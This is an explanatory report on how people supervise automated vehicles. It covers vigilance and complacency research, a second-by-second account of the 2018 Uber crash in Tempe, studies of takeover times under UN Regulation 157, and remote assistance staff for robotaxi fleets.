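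The varied group had taken longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor watching only the training session might have thought their course was worse. The pilots practised for about half an hour and took the test soon afterwards, so the experiment does not show how long the advantage lasts. It does suggest that a company should be wary of repeating the same ten failures at every refresher, even if staff get very good at them.

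### What faster reactions can achieve

Practice may also make people respond faster. Suppose it cuts the median response time in the earlier worked example from 3 seconds to 2.5 and changes nothing else. The miss probability would fall as follows.

| Time for the person | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99% | 97% |
| 3 seconds | 51% | 37% |
| 5 seconds | 17% | 10% |
| 10 seconds | 2.8% | 2.3% |
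| 20 seconds | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Reacting half a second faster helps when people have three to five seconds to respond. With 10 seconds or more, most of the remaining misses come from people who never respond, and faster reactions don't help them. Training for these longer windows should therefore focus on diagnosing the problem and choosing the right action, neither of which the table covers.

With one second to react, almost everyone still brakes too late. Drivers who expect to brake need roughly three-quarters of a second to get a foot on the pedal, and drivers taken by surprise typically need about a second and a half. In the earlier example of an obstacle 80 metres ahead, an attentive driver travelling at 95 km/h has only 1.1 seconds to start braking. A driver who has practised might brake in time in a simulator, where she expects the obstacle, but still hit it on the road. Slowing the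 car to 60 km/h would give her another 2.5 seconds, which is more than any training course could save.

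## Supervisors who must notice the failure themselves

When software misjudges a situation without detecting its mistake, no alarm sounds. The time available to intervene starts when the hazard becomes visible, and every second the supervisor spends looking elsewhere reduces that time. Safety drivers and Level 2 drivers routinely face this problem.

### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watch. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one small step every second. Volunteers watched it for two hours and had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times each half-hour at irregular intervals. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, then 26%, 27% and 28% in the next three. A telephone call partway through restored their performance, so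 tired eyes probably don't fully explain the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. Some think sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, while others think the mind wanders from a dull task. People may also become less willing to respond, because someone who has seen few signals expects few and wants more evidence before reporting one. A safety driver who has watched the car handle hundreds of pedestrians may likewise wait a little longer to see if it handles the next one.

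Bainbridge (1983) argued more broadly that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People watch badly when little happens, and they lose the skills for taking over because they no longer practise them. In a passage quoted in the blog commentary *Ironies of automation* (2020), Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Her concerns are just as relevant to automated road vehicles, according to a later paper on her work, *Ironies of Automation*.

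Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps in the last half-hour, so his figures don't support such a sharp limit. But they had a signal every two and a half minutes on average, whereas a supervisor may wait months for one. A pedestrian is also much easier to see than a double step on a blank dial, so the percentages themselves don't apply to driving.

### Why reliable automation gets less attention

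Supervisors also look away because they trust the machine. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers two tasks to do by hand while an automated system monitored engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it kept changing. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them.

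In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that overreliance, which psychologists call automation complacency, arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not remove it. It is also partly reasonable, because someone with other work to do gains little from checking a system each time if it is right 999 times in 1,000.

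Rare failures are also harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Better software can therefore make supervision worse, but it does not always make the combined system less safe. In 1,000 images, Wolfe's volunteers would have missed 35 of 500 tools in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. Harm rises only if the share of failures that supervisors miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. Suppose an update halves how often a car needs help, but its safety drivers relax and miss 30% of failures instead of 10%. Harmful failures then become 50% more common.

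As the software improves, drivers miss a larger share of its failures, but that share cannot exceed 100%. If drivers missed 10% of failures at first, a car that needs help 20 times less often is safer than before even if they miss every failure. The dangerous stage comes earlier, when the software is good enough that drivers stop paying attention but not good enough to drive alone. A developer who measured a 10% miss probability on an early prototype should not keep using that figure for later versions.

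### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph with one safety driver aboard. The table follows the reconstruction in the official US investigation report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

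| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object, either standing still or travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
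| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
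| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the woman at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not use her movement to predict her path. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed she would travel along the lane. The designers had not built the system to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber taught its safety drivers to expect this. The system reported no fault during the trip.

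#### What the safety driver could have done

The car came out of a curve 74 metres and 3.9 seconds before impact, with a clear view of the woman. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. The lower figure is slightly cautious because it subtracts the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, without allowing for the car covering less ground as it slows. Full braking from 44 mph takes about 21 metres, so the driver had roughly 2.6 seconds after the curve to start braking. Surprised drivers typically need about a second and a half to react, so someone watching the road would probably have stopped in time.

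By the same arithmetic, even if the car had begun braking fully only one second before impact, it would have hit the woman at about 13 mph instead of 39. But the driver was only just looking up at that moment.

Phone records show that the driver's personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She missed a failure that did not trigger an alarm.

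The NTSB ruled out the supervisor's licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. She held a valid licence and had completed three weeks of training, which included practice with jaywalking pedestrians. She had since driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

#### What the design had removed

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. That was almost exactly the last point at which full braking could have stopped the car in time. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, not just to make the impact less severe.

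Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also stopped in time or slowed considerably. The Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, giving the driver about 1.3 seconds to start braking.

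Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried a second employee, who logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave that task to the driver, who used a tablet, so that it could run more cars. A second employee could have spotted the pedestrian or discouraged the driver from watching television. Uber also had a camera pointing at each driver but rarely reviewed the footage. In its checks between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers using phones and dismissed nine of them.

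The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only the driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the television programme only played in the background. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put her in the car alone.

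Both accounts of responsibility are partly true. The driver broke a clear rule and could probably have prevented the death by following it. But Uber knew that drivers broke this rule, and it had removed most of the other protections that would have worked when a driver broke it.

### Driver assistance on ordinary roads

Owners of Level 2 cars supervise in the same way, but without a company's training or rules. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA estimated that the lorry had been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash. In Culver City, California, in 2018, another Tesla hit a parked fire engine. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes of both crashes.

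A larger NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, which closed in April 2024, examined 956 crashes. In 59 of them the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. An attentive driver would have had time to respond in most of these cases. The investigation does not measure how often supervision works, because it left out drivers who took over in time and avoided a crash. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add stronger warnings. After further crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

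Studies of ordinary drivers suggest that inattention under automation is common. Morando and colleagues (2021) examined 290 times when Tesla owners switched from Autopilot to manual driving. Drivers looked away from the road more before the switch than after it, often down at the centre screen. In another study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent drivers a Volvo with lane centring for four weeks. By the end, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

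### Cars that watch the driver

Manufacturers can use sensors to check that the driver is paying attention. Older systems mostly detect pressure on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while reading a message. Newer ones use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes.

How long each glance away lasts matters more than the total time spent looking away. Suppose a driver looks away for a third of the time, a hazard leaves a 2.6-second window as in Tempe, and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond once she looks up. She can then afford to keep looking away for 1.1 seconds after the hazard appears. If each glance lasts five seconds, she will respond too late to about 26% of such hazards. If it lasts two seconds, the figure is 15%, and with one-second glances it is zero. (This assumes that she always responds correctly when she is looking at the road.)

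UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, requires cars with Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 180 metres in that time. If the driver does not respond, the warnings escalate and the car eventually stops itself. The EU's separate rules on distraction warnings for new cars are stricter, requiring a warning when the driver looks down for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h.

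In Tempe, a five-second limit on looking away from the road would have triggered a warning about one second before impact, just after the last chance to stop. A 3.5-second limit would have left the driver about 1.3 seconds to start braking, which might have been enough. Either limit would also have triggered a warning earlier in the trip, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds, and that could have mattered more. Monitoring probably prevents crashes mainly by changing drivers' habits, because a warning during the glance that leads to a crash will often come too late.

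The evidence on drivers' habits is mixed. In 2024 IIHS reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. The number of times a driver responded too slowly and the warnings escalated fell by 64% between the first week and the last, but the drivers also spent more time on other activities as the weeks went by. They seem to have learned how much attention they had to show to keep the warnings from escalating. Those cars checked for hands on the wheel, so the result may not apply to systems that track the eyes.

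Drivers supervising an automated car can fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for about half an hour while it drove almost perfectly. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers watching the road, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Still, 21 of them hit the object while looking at it, so a gaze-tracking camera would have rated them all as attentive. They apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

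### Safety drivers in robotaxi tests

Robotaxi companies still use safety drivers when they test new software or enter a new city. Permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles in the 12 months to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). Tesla launched its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. That arrangement may work when stopping is the right response, but not when someone has to steer around a hazard. It also would not satisfy California's rule that a test driver must sit in the driver's seat.

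After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to putting two employees in each car and limited testing to 25 mph. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a manager. It cut the maximum time behind the wheel from 10 hours to four hours a shift, and required a break after two hours instead of four and a half. Mackworth's volunteers got worse within half an hour, so even the new schedule probably leaves long periods of reduced attention. The lower speed is the more dependable change because it gives everyone more time to react.

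A 2020 Waymo study suggests that a safety driver's intervention rarely prevents a collision. The company's cars had driven 6.1 million miles in Arizona with safety drivers aboard. Engineers simulated what would have happened after each takeover if the driver had not intervened, and found 29 cases that would have ended in contact, most of them minor, or about one every 210,000 miles. At 25 mph, a safety driver who spends 1,500 hours a year at the wheel would meet such a case every five or six years. The driver might take over many times in between as a precaution, which keeps some skills in use but gives little practice with emergencies.

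### The end of California's disengagement reports

For years California published *disengagement reports*, which showed how often each company's test cars left autonomous mode. Journalists and investors treated the reports as a ranking of the software, so a company would look worse if it told its safety drivers to intervene early, even though early intervention is safer. This gave companies a reason to discourage cautious takeovers.

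In April 2026 the California DMV ended disengagement reports, saying they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had collectively opposed the department's plan to expand them. Companies must still report system failures, defined as malfunctions or degradations that stop the system from driving reliably. They submit this data when they apply to change the terms of a driverless permit. They must also report hard braking, but the department dropped a requirement to explain what caused each event.

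The department was right that the raw counts were a poor measure of safety, but the reports also gave reasons for takeovers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used the Californian reports to draw up a first classification of what causes disengagements.

The new definition could also leave out the failures in which supervisors matter most. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure before it hit the pedestrian in Tempe. If an attentive driver had braked for her, the company might have classified the takeover as a response to a failure or as a precaution, and it would not have reported a precaution to California. To judge whether safety drivers catch failures that the system does not report, the department would need companies to simulate what would have happened without each takeover,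 as Waymo did. It would also need a sample of the cabin video to look for failures that the driver missed.

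## Drivers called back by a warning

A driver in a Level 3 car who is reading or watching a film relies on the takeover request. The time the driver has to intervene then depends on how early the car detects that it is reaching its limits and how long it can keep driving while the driver gets ready.

### The takeover sequence

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads on the centre screen, and heavy rain begins to impair the car's sensors. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) treats the rain as an "unplanned event" and requires the car to issue a takeover request as soon as it detects the problem. For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds.

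The table shows the sequence for a driver who does nothing. The distances assume that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered at 130 km/h | Distance covered at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal, adds sound or vibration, switches off built-in entertainment | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with vibration | 144 m | 67 m |
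| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to stop, with hazard lights on | 361 m | 167 m |
| 19 seconds (14 at 60 km/h) | Comes to a standstill | 524 m | 201 m |

The car is allowed to slow down during the first ten seconds, but not to stop unless the situation requires it, such as when a queue blocks the lane. The driver can take over at any point, even during the final braking, by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road ahead.

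The car must therefore wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it begins to stop. But it may begin to stop immediately after a severe failure, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

### What the car must handle in those ten seconds

Regulation No. 157 requires a sensor range of only 150 metres at 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and would reach an obstacle 150 metres away in 4.2 seconds. Stopping takes 130 metres at 5 m/s², the braking rate on which the regulation bases its sensor ranges, so the car must start braking within about half a second to avoid a collision. If it did not brake, a driver who took the full ten seconds to respond would do so almost six seconds after the crash.

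The driver therefore can't be the safeguard against an obstacle in the lane, and the regulation requires the car to handle it. Takeover requests suit problems that develop slowly or that the car can anticipate, though some of these are still difficult to handle. If the car detects the end of the lane markings from only 150 metres away, it must drive 210 metres without them before it may begin to stop.

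Slowing down straight away would help. A car that slows at 1 m/s² during the ten seconds covers 311 metres instead of 361, and is then travelling at 94 km/h. It needs 85 metres to stop from that speed, about half the distance it needs from 130 km/h.

### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. All involved cars at Level 2 or above, with the driver's hands off the wheel, and nearly all took place in simulators. (Five used a real car.)

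The 520 averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study. They then checked the results against correlations across all the studies and against a statistical model that combined both kinds of evidence. The table gives the comparisons within studies, with an asterisk marking those based on five studies or fewer.

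| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the collision or system limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
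| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

Regulation No. 157 does not fully address the effect of holding a device. The car must switch off its own screens when it issues a request, but a phone in the driver's hand stays on, and the driver has to find somewhere to put it. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display might be safer.

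Age had no consistent effect, although the studies compared groups as far apart as 20 and 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously or become less absorbed in other tasks.

### The slowest drivers

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the group averages differ, not how much individual drivers differ. Although the mean of 2.72 seconds is well below ten, a group that averages three seconds could include a driver who took 12. Regulators have to account for such drivers when they judge whether ten seconds is enough.

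The studies' averages also leave out the worst cases, because participants who never responded had no takeover time to include. A typical study had about 20 participants, and even if all 20 responded in time, the true probability of a miss could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are unsuitable for deciding how much time is safe.

Participants in these experiments probably also respond faster than ordinary drivers because they get practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time. An owner on a real motorway may not have had a request to take over for weeks. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so some participants may hurry less than they would on the road.

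The model in the meta-analysis can at least estimate the average for a particular situation. Suppose that a Level 3 driver is looking at a phone in their hand, with other traffic nearby, when the car sounds a takeover request with ten seconds to go. The model adds up the effects on the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time, *T*:

ln *T* = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3) − 0.213 (sound) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld) + 0.182 (traffic) − 0.219 (8 to 15 seconds available) = 1.426

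This gives a mean of 4.2 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal curve with the spread used in the earlier worked example (σ = 0.5), about 2.2% of the drivers who respond would take longer than ten seconds. With the range of spreads that EPRI measured in nuclear control rooms, the figure would be between 0.6% and 6%. Those crews did a very different job, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much the spread matters.

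An earlier model by Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018) predicts takeover times from six simulator experiments. The time available, traffic density and previous practice had significant effects, while the driver's age and the type of task made little difference. But every experiment used the same emergency, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so the model may not apply to takeover requests caused by rain or missing lane markings.

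### Good control comes later

Many researchers measure response time from the warning until the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane.

In a simulator study by Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018), nine in ten heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automation within about seven or eight seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds for the same share to look at a mirror and the speedometer. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to stabilise their position in the lane. At 130 km/h, a car covers well over a kilometre in that time.

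Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested awareness separately from steering. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once the scenes lasted about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver needs to know relative speed to judge whether it is safe to pull out in front of someone.

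Fast responses can even be a bad sign. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided more quickly but generally drove worse. Zhang and colleagues mention other experiments in which drivers who had little time or a high mental workload braked or steered quickly but hazardously.

Regulation No. 157 partly allows for this, since the car checks where the driver is looking before it accepts a hand on the wheel as a takeover. This check would detect a driver who grabs the wheel while still reading, but not one who has looked at the road for a second and hasn't seen the motorcycle behind.

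### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. A review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had three seconds available and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. In a separate experiment, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with three seconds left grabs the wheel, but one with a minute left may finish a sentence, put the book away, adjust the seat and check the mirrors. Some of that is dawdling, but much of it is preparation that makes the takeover safer.

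The time drivers take is therefore a poor measure of the time they need. Suppose a manufacturer gives drivers five seconds to take over in a test, and they do so in two. They may have hurried and skipped the mirrors, so the result doesn't show that five seconds is enough. Likewise, drivers who take 20 seconds to respond to a countdown may not need that long.

It also means that extending the window helps less than the earlier worked example suggested, because that example assumed the same response times for every window. Suppose a driver is reading a fixed screen, with no traffic nearby, when the car sounds a takeover request. With five seconds available, Zhang and colleagues' model predicts a mean response time of 2.15 seconds, and with σ at 0.5, about 2.6% of responses come too late. With ten seconds, the mean rises to 2.75 seconds and 0.2% come too late, compared with 0.04% if drivers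 had responded as quickly as before. Most of the benefit remains, and drivers also have time to look around.

### Is ten seconds enough?

Reviewers mostly give similar figures for how much warning drivers need. According to Zhang and colleagues, Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) considered less than seven seconds' warning too little for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues (2017) concluded from 17 studies that ten seconds seemed adequate, but added that the driver's state and the circumstances matter.

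A supporter of the rule can also point out that missing the deadline doesn't by itself cause a crash. If 2% of drivers miss it and one in 100 of the resulting automatic stops leads to harm, one request in 5,000 leads to harm this way. The danger of stopping on a motorway matters at least as much here as giving the driver a few extra seconds.

Critics have a strong case that even a 30-second warning might not be enough for a sleeping driver. In the meta-analysis, people with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers, but closing one's eyes in a simulator isn't the same as being asleep. People who wake from sleep can be slow and confused for several minutes.

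Under Regulation No. 157, the car must try to detect sleep before a takeover becomes necessary. It checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, steering input or deliberate head movements. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. At the slowest the rule allows, a driver who falls asleep would get the request after 45 seconds, and the car would begin to stop ten seconds later. At 130 km/h, it would have travelled two kilometres by then. This delay is tolerable if the car is working well, but the rule gives little protection if the driver dozes off just before the car needs the driver to take over.

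A driver absorbed in a film is harder to detect. They blink and move their head, which could be enough for the car to count them as available. They will probably also respond to a warning within ten seconds, but they may know almost nothing about the traffic when they do.

A driver who is startled by the warning, seizes the wheel after two seconds and glances at the road can end the automation with eight seconds unused. Such a driver may be the weakest point of the arrangement, because the automatic stop protects only people who don't respond. A longer minimum wait wouldn't help this driver. It might help if the car kept steering until the driver had looked at the road and mirrors for several seconds, but a driver who has seen something the car missed needs control immediately.

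Ten seconds seems reasonable for an awake driver to get their hands back on the wheel, but the evidence doesn't show that it is enough time to understand busy traffic. If the driver is asleep, the vehicle has to handle the situation itself.

### Fixed and adaptive windows

A fixed minimum warning time is easy to test and easy for drivers to learn, but it gives a driver who is looking ahead with empty hands the same ten seconds as one with a laptop on their knees. An adaptive system would estimate how long the driver needs and issue the request earlier if necessary.

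For planned events such as an exit, the car could easily give a minute's notice because it knows about them several kilometres in advance. Merat and colleagues found that drivers watched the road more steadily and steered better when they could predict the handover, which is another reason to announce it early.

For unplanned events, the car usually can't create extra time. At 130 km/h, it travels about 720 metres in twenty seconds, nearly five times the minimum sensor range. Messages from vehicles further ahead could reveal some problems at that distance, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using both these messages and longer-range sensors. Otherwise, the car has to adapt, for example by driving more slowly while the driver is absorbed in something or by allowing films only in slow traffic. When rain is on the way, it could tell the driver to put the laptop aside before its sensors reach their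 limit.

### The rules and the cars in late 2026

The latest proposed amendments to Regulation No. 157, which a UN working party backed in September 2026, do not change the ten-second period. One covers manufacturers' safety management and the other covers cars that may use the system in several countries. GlobalAutoRegs lists the vote on them for March 2027.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two parallel texts because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a global technical regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China, the EU, Japan and the United States were among those voting for it. The other is a draft UN regulation, provisionally No. 185. According to a United Nations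 notice (2026), it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

Under both texts, manufacturers must show through a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the system must also manage transitions between automated and manual control. A manufacturer whose cars hand control back would therefore need evidence that its drivers can handle the transition, and average takeover times from a simulator would be weak evidence. A proposed supplement would exclude lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from No. 157.

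Few cars currently put any of this into practice. Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts* lists only Mercedes, BMW and Honda as producing Level 3 cars in 2025, all with limited availability. BMW and Mercedes have since dropped theirs. According to S&P Global, however, BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that the company would return to Level 3 if a viable business model emerged.

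With so few cars in use, most of the evidence on takeovers will probably keep coming from simulators. But cars approved under Regulation No. 157 must carry a recorder that logs each takeover request, the reason for it, how the driver switched the system off and whether the car started an automatic stop. The timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, which is precise enough to count how many owners in real traffic let the ten seconds run out but too coarse to measure the effect of a different warning sound.

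## Remote staff who support driverless fleets

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so when its software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed, it sends a question to someone in an office, perhaps on another continent. That person's job is mostly to get stuck cars moving again, not to prevent crashes. Whether this works depends on how many cars need help at once and how often the answers are right.

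### One request from start to finish

In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox described roughly the same sequence in their replies.

If cones block a robotaxi's lane and the software finds no way past them that it rates as safe, the car slows or stops and sends a request for help. At Motional, the request includes a plan for someone to approve.

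A car's request for help joins a queue, and Waymo's system assigns it to an available worker certified for that type of question. Choosing a path around an obstacle, for example, takes more skill than checking whether the seats are dirty. Waymo's workers don't watch particular cars between requests, so the worker is probably seeing the street for the first time. Live video reaches workers in the United States about 0.15 seconds late. Zoox also shows its workers what the car's software has detected and its planned next move.

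Some questions need only a yes or no, such as whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus with its lights flashing. For the cones, she might approve the car's plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row. Waymo says only that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". The software stays in control throughout and, according to Waymo, usually resolves the problem before anyone answers.

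When an answer arrives, the software checks it against what the sensors now detect. One of Waymo's videos shows a car delaying a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the path is clear, the car moves off and the worker becomes available to help other cars.

### Advice, and some remote driving

The software keeps driving if the connection fails while someone is advising a car, but a failure during remote driving leaves the car with no driver until the software takes back control. Most of the seven companies rule out remote driving altogether.

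Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a similar tool with which specially trained staff could move a car that has stopped on a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training.

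Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis in China, has been more open to remote driving. In 2020 it presented a service that lets a person at a control desk take over a stuck car through a 5G link.

The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures that some companies later gave to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, which published them in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way network delay |
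|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | No | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
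| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora (lorries) | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | No | Not given |

Only Waymo gave enough figures to estimate a staffing ratio. According to Waymo, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though some of the vehicles will have been parked or charging, and the 70 include the team that deals with collisions. Waymo treats its actual ratio as a trade secret.

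Waymo disclosed at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that about half of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. Those workers need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill setting standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and the delay in their connection to the vehicles.

Working hours vary between companies. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Long shifts may matter less for remote assistants than for safety drivers, who have to watch the road for hours. But after hours of routine questions, an assistant could easily answer the next one without looking closely.

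The questions also change as the software improves. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but by early 2026 only about 6% did, because the cars had become better at driving around them. If other companies have had the same experience, their staff now get fewer easy questions and a larger share of strange ones.

### Why remote staff rarely prevent a crash

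In the Tempe crash, an attentive driver would have had about 2.6 seconds to start braking. A remote assistant would probably have needed longer than that just to understand the scene. Volunteers in a study by Lu, Coster and de Winter took 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the surrounding cars were, and a car at 25 mph travels 78 to 134 metres in that time. The assistant would also have needed a request for help to prompt her to look, and Uber's software never detected a need for help.

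Waymo told Senator Markey that it does not design remote requests to help avoid collisions in real time. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road near a school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car braked by itself. After the impact, a remote worker helped with the emergency call and with moving the car to the kerb.

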